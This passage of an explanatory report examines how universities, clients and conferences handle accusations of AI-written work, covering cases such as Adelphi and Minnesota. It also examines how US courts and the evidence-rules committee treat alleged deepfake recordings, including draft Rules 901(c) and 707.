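The Council of State ruled against two other students in the same summer. Ali (2026) reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* that a Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references. The earlier version was decisive in Groningen because it supported a specific account of when AI was used and what it affected. Without it, the explanation would have been hard to tell from an excuse. In an appeal at the Dutch Open Universiteit, a student blamed wrong references on EndNote, a citation manager. A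 panel could test that claim by checking the entries stored in the program.

### The interview

Interviews usually test whether the student understands the text, which is useful but doesn't establish who wrote it, because a student can study an AI-written essay the night before, and a student who wrote their own can forget what it said months later. The OIA advises allowing for the time that has passed and asking how the student prepared the work. Good questions would be why the student chose a source, what they cut, and where the argument changed. The viva of the student who had used Grammarly covered only the subject matter, and the university relied on its outcome alone.

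In a case at Maastricht University, the examination board argued that a student could not explain key concepts in her own paper and that she wrote far better than she spoke. The second point is much weaker than the first, because people working in a second language normally write better than they speak. When writing, they have time, a dictionary and sometimes a permitted proofreader.

Panels can also misreport a student's answers. In the partly upheld complaint, the university stated that the student had admitted in the viva to using AI for translating and paraphrasing. The OIA read the full transcript and found that the student had said only that they used Google to look up synonyms. The finding of collusion with another person stood, because the evidence showed more outside help than the university's proofreading policy allowed. Without a transcript, the student probably could not have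 disproved the supposed admission.

A genuine admission usually settles the case. One student, who had not declared any AI use on the submission form, told the examiners during a viva that AI had helped write their dissertation. The student later complained that the university had given them no credit for being honest. The OIA rejected the complaint because the university had also looked at draft notes and written responses, had a clear policy, and had pointed the student to the rules during an earlier misconduct case. Recording the interview also matters because accused students sometimes say that staff pushed them to confess. Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* describes a lawsuit containing that allegation, brought by a suspended Yale business student whose exam GPTZero had flagged.

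### Who decides, and who hears the appeal

Oelze seems to have thought he was only reporting a suspicion. After the finding, he wrote to Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to look at the file and "make their own decision". Instead, he wrote, the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again, and he encouraged Newby to do so. If he was right about the system, nobody had weighed the evidence, because he had left that to the office and the office had adopted his judgment.

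Newby's appeal then went to Lacombe, who had issued the finding. Lacombe replied that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and concluded that Oelze's evidence and reasoning met the university's standards. He did not mention the two detector results from Newby's parents.

Those results were weak evidence, as clean detector results often are, and the parents had chosen the tools. Lacombe could have explained in two sentences why they were rejected, but left them out, so Newby had nothing to challenge and a court had no sign that anyone had read them. Similar gaps appear throughout the OIA's cases. One university dismissed an appeal saying only that "the grounds had not been met".

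Internal appeals can still correct mistakes. Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown overturned an F this way. In *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student Accused of AI*, the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore concludes from the Adelphi case that someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

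### What the New York court ordered

Newby sued in July 2025. New York's Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, gives private universities wide discretion over discipline. It asks only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules in substance. On 28 January 2026 Marber ruled against Adelphi on four grounds:

- Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which the finding and the failed appeal both rested.
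- Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, a right in its Code of Conduct.
- The same code required a meaningful hearing and a finding based on the preponderance of the information, yet Lacombe had not considered Newby's detector results.
- Because Lacombe heard the appeal against his own finding, it was not a meaningful appeal.

Adelphi argued that only its separate Code of Academic Integrity applied, which would have removed the right to an adviser. Marber disagreed because nothing in the Code of Conduct excluded academic cases. A university with two overlapping codes should expect a court to hold it to the more protective one.

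The email is the least convincing of the four grounds. Oelze wrote that he had expected someone else to decide, and he never took back his view that AI produced the essay. The other three grounds concern the university's own procedure and would probably have been enough on their own.

Marber annulled the finding and the denial of the appeal, rescinded the sanction and ordered Adelphi to expunge Newby's record. She did not order the refund of tuition and costs that he had also requested, and she did not decide who wrote the essay. Newby told Newsday that it felt "incredible to finally have my name cleared". The ruling did clear it for practical purposes, but a different officer who followed every step might have reached the same finding based on the same score.

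### A student who lost

Five days later, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion of Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota. Yang had taken an eight-hour qualifying exam in August 2024 under instructions that banned AI tools. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), the graders found that his answers did not resemble his earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered. They also compared the answers with ChatGPT's output and found near-identical examples and some exact matches.

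The university gave Yang most of the procedural protections that Adelphi had not given Newby. He filed a 35-page defence and had an advocate at a formal hearing, where both sides questioned witnesses. The panel voted five to zero against him, according to *Order of Dismissal* (McKenzie, 2025). A vice provost then heard his appeal and upheld the expulsion.

Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the panel credited the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. It did not rely on detector evidence. The court ruled that the panel's evidence was substantial enough to support its finding.

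The panel gave some of that evidence too much confidence. In tests, people have mostly done little better than chance at spotting AI text, and the graders' experience does not guarantee that they do better. The matches with ChatGPT are stronger evidence, but how much they prove depends on how often honest answers to the same questions also match its output. Students who have read the same textbooks will use the same standard examples. The university could have measured this by comparing ChatGPT's output with other candidates' answers, or with answers written before ChatGPT existed. Neither LCW nor Brown mentions such a comparison. Exact matches of long, unusual phrases would be hard to explain innocently, but matching examples alone might not be.

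Disclosure was also imperfect. Yang argued that the university gave him the link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. The court answered that he had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months. When his advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers at the hearing, the chair stopped it because the panel "does not create new evidence". That rule is sensible, but it is fair only if the student gets the graders' prompts and outputs early enough to run his own tests before the hearing.

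The panel found it more likely than not that Yang had used AI. Under that standard, wrongly expelling a student counts as no worse than letting a cheat stay. Few people would accept that for an expulsion, especially one that also ended the student's legal right to remain in the United States, as Yang's did. The student at the Open Universiteit argued, citing Council of State rulings, that fraud must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. A university could reasonably require a standard between these two for expulsion and keep "more likely than not" for cases where the penalty is resubmitting an essay.

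The two rulings are consistent because neither court reconsidered who wrote the work. Adelphi lost because of its procedure, and Minnesota won largely because it had held a proper hearing. The result in court may therefore not match whether the student used AI. An innocent student's best chance of a correct decision is at the university's own hearing, where someone still examines the essay.

Going to court is also slow and public. Newby waited almost fourteen months after the original finding. Yang filed several lawsuits, and a federal court dismissed one in October 2025, partly because he had not yet used all his remedies in Minnesota. A University of Michigan student may not sue anonymously over alleged wrongful discipline, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), so she can clear her record only by attaching her name to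 the accusation. Early relief is also hard to get. Fisher Phillips' *Court Backs School in AI Cheating Case* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts refused, at a preliminary stage, to expunge a high-school student's record or change his grade.

### How much a detector counts, and for whom

Most of the criticism in the OIA's rulings concerned evidence that universities had withheld or ignored, and decisions they had not explained. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) presented the rulings as a rebuke to universities that had relied too heavily on detectors. The OIA did criticise one university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. But it never found that a detector had given a wrong result, and in the autistic student's case it accepted that the panel had looked beyond the score.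 Dropping the detector would not have fixed the problems with evidence and explanations, and Yang's case shows that a university can expel a student without relying on one.

In the most instructive of the six cases, an MBA student complained that a marker had used AI to write feedback on a dissertation, and offered a detector's result as proof. The university replied that such tools are not conclusive and relied on the marker's account of how they had assessed the work. The OIA agreed that this account deserved more weight than the detector's result.

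That is a fair way to treat a marker, and students should be treated the same way. If a university believes a marker's plausible account over a detector, it needs a reason specific to the case for not believing a student's. The marker did have additional support, because a second marker had also graded the work and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. Drafts or a tutor's statement can provide similar support for a student. Newby's tutor may have seen some of the essay being written, but nothing in Marber's account suggests that Adelphi asked.

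Nobody knows how often universities get these cases wrong. The OIA chose its six cases for their lessons, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Advance HE's *Governance News Alert* reports that the OIA received 4,234 complaints on all subjects in 2025, and that about one in five closed cases ended in the student's favour. The OIA's *System under strain highlighted* adds that AI cases have not grown rapidly. The OIA suspects that students who get a light penalty or a chance to learn the rules rarely complain. Some universities lack the records to calculate a reversal rate. The University of East Anglia, for example, said in reply to a freedom of information request (*FOI_25-138 Artificial Intelligence and academic misconduct*) that it does not routinely record which misconduct cases involve AI.

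### Editors, publishers and conferences

An editor or client usually owes a freelance writer none of these steps. NPR reported that Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who has written nonfiction for more than 20 years, submitted a sample for a job developing a book proposal, and the prospective client emailed her that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw told the client that she had written every word. She let the matter drop because the job was minor, but she has since changed the way she writes.

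The client had little reason to investigate, since it could presumably hire another ghostwriter and would lose almost nothing by wrongly rejecting McGraw, who lost the job. Decision-makers who aren't harmed by false positives will tolerate too many of them. If many clients use the same few detectors, a writer whose natural style triggers them may lose one small job after another, and no single client will think the decision important enough to review.

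Even so, a client can do better at little expense. It can name the tools and the flagged passages in one email. It would also learn more from a short call about the sample, or from paying the writer to write a paragraph on a shared screen, than from a third detector, since detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

When a publisher withdraws a book or a jury takes back a prize, the decision is public and may harm the author's reputation for years, so the harm is closer to that of an expulsion. The publisher also has better evidence than a client judging a sample. It may hold successive manuscripts, tracked changes and months of letters in which the author explained choices to an editor. It should examine that material before announcing anything, and someone other than the book's editor should decide, because the editor has a reputation to protect either way. A contract clause saying what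 AI help is allowed would prevent some of the disagreement, since an author may have used AI for research or copy-editing without thinking of it as writing.

Conferences have to judge many cases in little time. When Desai and colleagues used Pangram to check peer reviews, it flagged 770. A fifteen-minute interview about each would take about 190 hours, and organisers usually have only weeks. Where the rules let reviewers polish their English with AI, some of the flagged reviews will not have broken them.

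A conference can still act on errors in a review. If the review criticises an experiment that the paper does not contain, the organisers can disregard that criticism, whoever wrote it. They can also pass the authors' questions to the reviewer, who should be able to defend the criticisms. This serves as an interview and takes almost no extra work. The organisers should be more careful with penalties, because rejecting a reviewer's own paper over a flagged review would also punish co-authors who had nothing to do with it. They should first show the reviewer the flagged text and allow a reply.

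### Whether an honest writer can prove it

A student in England or Wales accused of using AI does not formally have to prove authorship, but once a detector has flagged the essay, a student who offers no evidence of having written it is likely to lose. A freelance writer has to persuade the client from the start. Both therefore depend on drafts, which are weaker evidence than people hope.

In the earlier example, AI wrote 10% of the university's essays and 91% of flags were right. Suppose half of honest students can produce a version history in which the essay grows over several days, and one in ten AI users can fake one. If a flagged student produces a history, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2, and the probability of AI use falls from 91% to 67%. If the student can't, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and the probability rises to 95%.

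A missing draft history barely changes the estimate, because so many honest people don't keep one. But a student who did keep one would still lose on the balance of probability. The result changes if the panel studies the history closely, because someone retyping a chatbot's answer tends to produce finished sentences in order, whereas someone composing usually leaves false starts, moved paragraphs and abandoned notes. If only one AI user in a hundred could fake a record that passes this check, the ratio would be 0.02 and the probability that the student used AI would drop to 17%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a panel should read the drafts rather than just note that they exist.

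Writers who expect such a dispute can prepare by working in a program that saves versions automatically, keeping their notes and sources, and not pasting in text they wrote elsewhere, since that looks the same as pasting from a chatbot. It also helps to save the text from before and after any permitted use of AI, as the Groningen student in effect did with his reference list.

Some honest writers will have no record of their writing process to offer, because they write in one sitting, by hand, or in a web form that keeps no history. A university should then interview them about how they worked and compare the text with their earlier writing, which they should have a chance to comment on. If the evidence is still inconclusive, the student should win, because the burden of proof is on the university.

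## How courts decide whether a recording is genuine

In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear a disputed recording, and the jury then decides whether it is genuine and what it proves. Lawyers and judges disagree about how sure the judge should be that a possible deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) is genuine before letting the jury hear it.

### What Rule 901 requires

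Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low bar. The side offering an item, called the proponent, needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the item is what the proponent says it is. A judge who thinks a recording has only a 30% chance of being genuine should still admit it if a reasonable juror could believe the witness who vouches for it, usually someone who knows the voice or the scene.

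A court can accept a recording as authentic on little evidence. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 federal case in Virginia over a settlement agreement, the plaintiff offered a recording of a phone call. The defendant denied being the speaker and called the recording a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge ruled that testimony from a person who knew the defendant's voice was enough to authenticate the recording. Law professor Daniel Capra discusses the case in a memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. Capra, the committee's reporter, objects that a good deepfake can fool exactly the people who know the voice.

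A friend's testimony that they recognise a speaker's voice is weak evidence that a recording is genuine if a clone would probably fool them too. Suppose a judge thinks a recording is equally likely to be genuine or cloned, and that the friend would recognise the voice in 95% of genuine recordings. If the cloning is crude and would fool the friend 5% of the time, the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.95 for fabrication, and the probability of fabrication falls from 50% to 5%. If the cloning is good and would fool the friend 80% of the time, the probability falls only to 46%. The testimony is then almost worthless for deciding whether the recording is genuine, even though the friend is just as honest and attentive. Under Rule 901, it still gets the recording in front of the jury.

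### Challengers with little more than suspicion

In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa man accused of sexual abuse argued before and throughout his trial that a video of the abuse might be a deepfake. In 2026, the Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the decision to admit the video because he had pointed to nothing in the record that supported the theory. The court also treated whether the video was fake as a question of the evidence's weight, which is for the jury to decide, and he had told the jury it was fake without offering any evidence.

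The defendant in *United States v. Martinez*, a federal case in California, claimed that some wiretap recordings were altered or made by AI, and asked to inspect the original wiretap equipment. The court refused. It expected the government to authenticate the recordings by showing that the wiretap system produced accurate results, and left the defendant free to take his claim to the jury. Capra calls this "less than ideal", since the jury may hear an accusation that no judge has tested. Refusing the inspection may also deprive a truthful defendant of his best source of evidence.

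In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing a Las Vegas casino pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in surveillance footage of his encounter with security and said someone had inserted speech he never uttered. The police filed a declaration that they had no means of adding audio or video to their footage, the casino's owner filed a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage. The plaintiff had no expert, and he lost. Because he was seeking sanctions over destroyed or altered evidence, he also had to prove that his claim was more likely true than not, which is more than someone only objecting to an exhibit would have to prove.

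New York's highest court was much stricter with the side offering the recording. *Matter of M.S.* was a family court case about videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. In February 2026, the Court of Appeals held by four votes to three that the side offering the videos had not properly authenticated them. The majority was troubled that a party with technical skills had had custody of the files. The match between the furniture in the videos and the real room was not enough, because most forgers start with real footage and change only what they need to.

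The majority was right about the furniture. A forger working from a real video of the room would get the furniture right, so we can learn almost nothing from the match about whether someone altered the rest. But it is unclear what evidence would have been enough. Judge Singas, dissenting, read the ruling as requiring an expert in video authentication even when the deepfake claim has no support. Another dissenter, Judge Troutman, asked how anyone could now prove a video genuine without circumstantial evidence. Dissenters tend to read a ruling as broadly as possible, and later courts may read this one more narrowly. For now, anyone offering a contested video in New York will probably need more than a witness who recognises the room.

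### Fabrications that reached the courts

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted videos of a supposed witness. In 2025 Judge Victoria Kolakowski found that two of them were made with generative AI. The speaker was monotone and robotic, and her mouth did not match her words. Her accent, gestures and expression also differed from those of the same witness in another exhibit. The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6, although the plaintiffs' account required a much newer model. In a doorbell camera photograph, someone had placed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

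Kolakowski dismissed the case as a sanction. She still suspected the plaintiffs' other exhibits, but wrote that the court "does not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to determine whether they were authentic. Because she dismissed the case, she did not have to decide. A judge in a custody case could not avoid that question as easily, because someone has to decide where the child will live even if a parent has forged evidence.

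The defects in the videos made this an easy case. *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* (Heaton, Cleary and Navin, 2026) attributes the detection of the forgery to the plaintiffs' use of obsolete technology. A forger with a current model would probably have produced a more natural voice and could also have changed the phone named in the metadata.

An informant in Texas gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the docket. The details came out in January 2026, when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that generative AI produced the material.

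A stricter version of Rule 901 would not have prevented that indictment, because the rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply to grand juries. Emergency court orders raise a similar problem. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, imagines a spouse cloning his voice to make a threatening message and taking it to a courthouse. He thinks any judge would sign a restraining order. If the accused is not there to object, a rule that applies only when someone challenges a recording cannot help until after the order is signed.

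### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the committee's working draft of a new rule for alleged deepfakes. Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee. The draft has two steps:

1. The challenger must produce evidence sufficient to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. Simply calling it a deepfake does not count.
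2. If the challenger does that, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never hears it.

The first step could be too hard or too easy to satisfy. At the committee's meeting in May 2026, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice asked how anyone could satisfy it if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that a challenger could point to facts outside the recording, such as which device it came from. Furman worried that the step would be too easy, because a defendant could satisfy it with a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video.

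Furman's worry seems more realistic. The first step uses the same low standard that proponents must meet under Rule 901. If a friend's testimony that "this is his voice" can support a finding that a recording is genuine, the alleged speaker's sworn denial can probably support a finding that it is fake. The risk of a perjury charge would deter some false denials, but many people sued over a recording would still sign one.

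In September Capra proposed a list of facts that could help a challenger meet the first step. According to Brinsa, it includes:

- missing or odd metadata, and inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artefacts, and glitches in the sound or its synchronisation
- a copy offered without the original file
- gaps in custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
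- independent evidence that contradicts the item

These facts differ greatly in strength. Contradictory evidence, such as proof that the person was in another city, can be close to decisive. Missing metadata is very weak evidence, because genuine files often lose theirs too. Using generative AI tools is now so common that it is little evidence of dishonesty. A judge should ask how often each fact occurs with genuine recordings, rather than just count how many of them the challenger can show.

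### Why a familiar witness would no longer be enough

At the second step, the judge weighs the evidence and decides whether the item is probably genuine. According to the committee's draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough, because the witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is real. In the example with the good clone, the friend's testimony left a 46% chance of fabrication. The recording would barely pass the second step, and only because the judge started from even odds. If the challenger's evidence had first raised the chance of fabrication to 70%, the friend's testimony would lower it only to 66%, and the judge would have to exclude the recording.

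The proponent would do better with evidence that a forger could not easily supply. Suppose the phone company has a record of a call between the two people at the right time, and that such a record would exist for 95% of genuine recordings and 10% of fabricated ones. Together with the friend's testimony, the record would lower the chance of fabrication from 70% to about 17%. But if the forger knew about a real call and invented only its content, the record would exist either way and would not help show whether the recording was genuine. The original file on the phone that made the recording would then matter more.

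Even a "more likely than not" standard would let prosecutors play a recording that had a 49% chance of being fake. But the jury must still find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant may challenge the recording in front of the jury. The committee compared this to confessions, where the judge rules on whether the police coerced the defendant, and the defendant can then raise the same point with the jury.

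### Notice and scope

Under the draft, a challenger who planned to present evidence of fabrication would have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court ordered otherwise. This is meant to give the other side time to respond and to avoid a dispute between experts in the middle of a trial. The committee decided against requiring written notice, so raising the issue at a pretrial conference could be enough. It also set no fixed deadline, because a party may find the signs of a fake late, or first see the item when the other side produces it at trial.

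A challenger can already lose by raising the argument too late. In *Freedman Normand Friedland v. Cyrulnik*, a 2023 dispute in New York, a party submitted its expert report on an allegedly manipulated video too late, so the court's order gives little guidance on the merits. In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia*, a man claimed after his conviction that prosecutors had used doctored body-camera footage. The court found that he had brought some of his claims too late and others in the wrong kind of proceeding.

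The Department of Justice doubts that the notice requirement would work in criminal cases. Shapiro predicted that judges would routinely excuse defendants, who do not want to reveal their strategy, from giving notice. That is a fair concern, but the first step would still protect prosecutors, who would not have to call an expert to answer an unsupported last-minute accusation.

The draft covers documents and text as well as recordings, but only if someone allegedly used generative AI to fake them. This limit is partly meant to keep challengers from attacking security footage merely because someone sharpened it with ordinary AI software. Capra also argues that other fakes are easier to detect, and that a broader rule would unsettle the law on social media evidence. The limit is awkward, though, because the low standard might still apply when a challenger can show that someone altered a recording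 but not what kind of software they used. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that reviews such drafts, asked why the new procedure should not cover all alleged forgeries.

Capra told the committee that the draft would change the results in *Burnley* and *M.S.* The probable effects on the cases described so far are less certain than that:

| Case | What supported the challenge | What the court did | Probable effect of the draft |
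|---|---|---|---|
| *Amyda* | Nothing in the record | Admitted the video | None |
| *Martinez* | A claim of fabrication | Refused inspection and left the claim for the jury | No inquiry by the judge without evidence |
| *DeMissie* | A jolt in the footage and the plaintiff's own account | Rejected the claim | Step one arguable; the forensic report would probably satisfy step two |
| *Burnley* | The defendant's denial | Accepted a familiar witness | If the denial met step one, the plaintiff would need more |
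| *M.S.* | A technically skilled party's custody of the files | Excluded the videos | Depends on whether an opportunity to tamper counts as evidence |
| *Mendones* | Visible defects, a comparison video and implausible metadata | Dismissed the case | Exclusion of the fakes, with dismissal still a separate sanction |

*M.S.* is the most doubtful case, because Capra's later list includes gaps in custody that create an opportunity for tampering, and the New York majority could have said it had found something very similar.

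### A contrast with England and Wales

Under rule 32.19 of the Civil Procedure Rules in England and Wales, a party who receives a recording or other document from the other side during disclosure is taken to admit that it is authentic, unless that party serves a notice requiring proof at trial. The party must serve the notice by the last date for serving witness statements or within seven days of disclosure, whichever is later.

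An English challenger therefore faces a firmer deadline than the American draft would set, but can require proof without any evidence of fabrication. This suits a system in which judges almost always decide civil cases without a jury. A separate hearing to keep a fake from the decision-maker would achieve little, because the same judge would conduct both the hearing and the trial. The loser also usually pays much of the winner's costs, which discourages people from demanding proof of recordings they know to be genuine. An American court that copied only the notice procedure would allow the same easy challenges without that deterrent.

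### How often judges see these disputes

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges about deepfakes. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the results. The survey received replies from 931 judges, 45% of those invited. Only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording in their court as a deepfake. Ten had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of about 28 challenges at most.

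| Question | Judges who had met a challenge | Judges who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Would amend the rules on authenticity | 5 of 15 (33%) | 487 of 889 (55%) |
| Required, or would require, an initial showing from the challenger | 8 of 17 (47%) | 745 of 905 (82%) |

The 17 judges in the second row include two who skipped the question about whether they had met a challenge. With so few judges, a gap of this size could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that experience makes judges less worried. The second row is more useful because about half of the judges who had faced the issue did not insist on any initial showing, though most judges say they would.

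Judges also disagree about what the showing should be. Of the 679 inexperienced judges who described it, 42% wanted at least some minimal evidence, 35% would accept an argument giving reasons for suspicion, and only 3% wanted expert evidence. Many judges would thus start an inquiry on less than the draft demands, so the 82% figure is somewhat weaker support for the draft's first step than it appears.

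The survey counted challenges, so it missed any fabrication that nobody noticed. The committee learned of the Texas case only because one judge mentioned it in an answer. The survey also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes. According to Brinsa, a Virginia state judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. The figure of fifteen judges is good evidence that federal courts are not yet overwhelmed, but weak evidence of how many fakes courts have accepted as genuine.

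### Whether the courts need a new rule

Opponents of a new rule say that forgery is an old problem that judges know how to handle. Presenting fake evidence is also a crime, which deters some people. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools they needed, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so. The law professor Ed Cheng expects that as fakes become common, jurors will come to trust a recording only as far as they trust the witness who presents it.

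Cheng's argument is strongest when a witness is lying, because cross-examination may expose the lie, and weaker when an honest witness mistakenly believes the recording is genuine. Capra adds that jurors may be misled for years before they adjust, and that they would then distrust genuine recordings as well as fake ones.

The Department of Justice has more practical objections. Shapiro warned that the rule might encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. The federal defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft for comment. The first step would protect prosecutors from baseless claims, but they would also bear most of the burden at the second step because they offer much of the recorded evidence in criminal cases.

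Capra's main argument for the rule is that judges need a higher standard once a challenger has presented credible evidence. He thinks they will do better than jurors because they will see the problem repeatedly. That is doubtful at present, since 98% of the judges surveyed had never encountered a deepfake challenge, and legal training did not help in the experiment by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier. Judges still have other advantages, because they can examine custody records and expert reports before the jury is exposed to a vivid recording it may find hard to forget.

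The second step is a stronger reason to change the rules than the first. Judges can already dismiss an unsupported accusation, as the Iowa court did, although *M.S.* shows that not every court will. But when the accusation is credible, judges cannot easily raise the standard of proof for a recording under the existing rules. A committee member raised the possibility of doing so in May, and another replied that Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a jury to find the item authentic.

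The former judge Paul Grimm and the researcher Maura Grossman have made a rival proposal. As quoted in NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025), it would require the challenger to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI was used to fabricate or alter the item. The proponent would then have to show that the item's probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger. Unlike the committee's draft, this lets the judge consider how much harm a fake would do. However, a recording's value as evidence depends mostly on whether it is genuine, so the judge would still have to decide that, without a stated standard of proof.

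### Where the committee stood after October 2026

In May the committee decided that an amendment was not warranted "at least for now", because few courts had encountered deepfakes. It kept working on the draft to have it ready if needed, and arranged to hear from technical experts and lawyers in the autumn. Capra had calculated that a rule published for comment in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. A year's delay would move the earliest date to December 2029.

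The committee met in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people could not tell the output of recent models from authentic media. Both work on marking AI content, so they know the subject well but have a professional interest in marks as the alternative to detection. Anderson's statement is a forecast. The panel also included independent forensic researchers.

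The draft brought to that meeting was a working draft that the committee had not approved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid objections to the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. In the meantime, a federal judge facing an alleged deepfake must apply the ordinary Rule 901. Lawyers can cite the draft as a sensible way to organise the dispute, as Singas did in New York, but it has no legal force.

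### Dismissing genuine recordings as fake

A party can also benefit from deepfakes without making one. This is the liar's dividend, and in court it is usually a lawyer suggesting to the jury that a damaging recording could be AI-generated. In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), the image-forensics researcher Hany Farid gives the example of lawyers claiming that someone tampered with genuine police body-camera footage. He expects this to persuade some people where the police are distrusted. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports that defence lawyers have begun to use what it calls "the deepfake defense".

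Draft Rule 901(c) would not directly stop this, because it controls whether the jury hears the recording, not what lawyers say about it afterwards. Furman points to two existing tools. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the risk of confusing or prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a defendant wanted to demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message. An appeals court upheld the judge's decision to exclude the demonstration, because nothing connected it to the messages in his case.

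Judges can also control closing arguments and other statements by lawyers. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and a federal court in New York overturned the judgment the defendant had won. The judges in *Martinez* and *Amyda* could have used this power to require some foundation before the jury heard the word "deepfake".

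They would have to use it carefully. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, has warned the committee that someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene. If a defendant testifies "that is not me," the jury should hear it even without expert support, because it is evidence about the recording, unlike a lawyer's general claim that "AI can fake anything these days."

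### Paying for an expert

A serious dispute over a recording can require an expert, whatever the standard of proof, and one side can often afford an expert more easily than the other. In *DeMissie*, the casino's side had a forensic analyst, while the plaintiff had only his own observations. If Singas is right about *M.S.*, New York courts now expect an expert even in family court, where many people have no lawyer.

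Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert whose article the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprinted, recommends examining the device that supposedly made the recording. A phone keeps traces of when and how it created a file, and the file should be consistent with the others stored around it. If a threatening message appears only in a screenshot, with no matching entry in the phone's message database or backups, someone probably made it up. The examination can still miss a fake if someone photographs an AI image on a monitor, because the phone will show that it really took the photo.

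Device evidence also favours whoever has the device. Brinsa argues that as it becomes harder to show from a file alone that it is genuine, people who hold records of the file's history will have the advantage. A company with logged security cameras can document its footage from the start, while a tenant who received a voicemail and later lost the phone has only a copy. Judges should take this into account when they ask why a party did not produce the original, and should order early access when the other side or a telephone company has the original.

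A party that can't afford an expert may want to submit a detector's score instead. The committee's other AI proposal, draft Rule 707, would limit this at trial. It would apply to AI output that a party offers without an expert witness but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. That party would have to show that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Under the revised text, showing this would ordinarily require an expert, except in unusual cases where other proof, such as convincing validation studies, is enough.

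A printout with the result "97% likely AI" would rarely pass that test by itself. Under the draft note, the questions include whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side can examine it. Those are the right questions about a detector, since a tool that works on clean studio audio may fail on a compressed voicemail. The committee published an earlier version of Rule 707 in 2025 and received more than 70 comments, but in May 2026 it decided to study the issue further rather than republish the revised text.

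Even if the committee adopted both drafts, a challenger might still use the score at the first step of Rule 901(c). When judges decide whether to admit an item, the only evidence rules that bind them are those on privilege, so they could consider a score that the jury would never see. They should then ask what the detector's false positive rate is on similar recordings and whether the challenger tried other detectors first.

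Judges can make some useful checks without an expert. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute advise them to ask where the item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what other evidence supports it. The answers will settle some disputes and narrow others to a single file or a few seconds of audio, which is cheaper to examine. If the case still depends on a forensic question and only one side can pay for an expert, a federal judge can appoint a neutral one under Rule 706. In civil cases the judge can divide the cost between the parties, and should consider making the side that can afford it pay more.

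## How copyright offices and courts divide human from machine authorship

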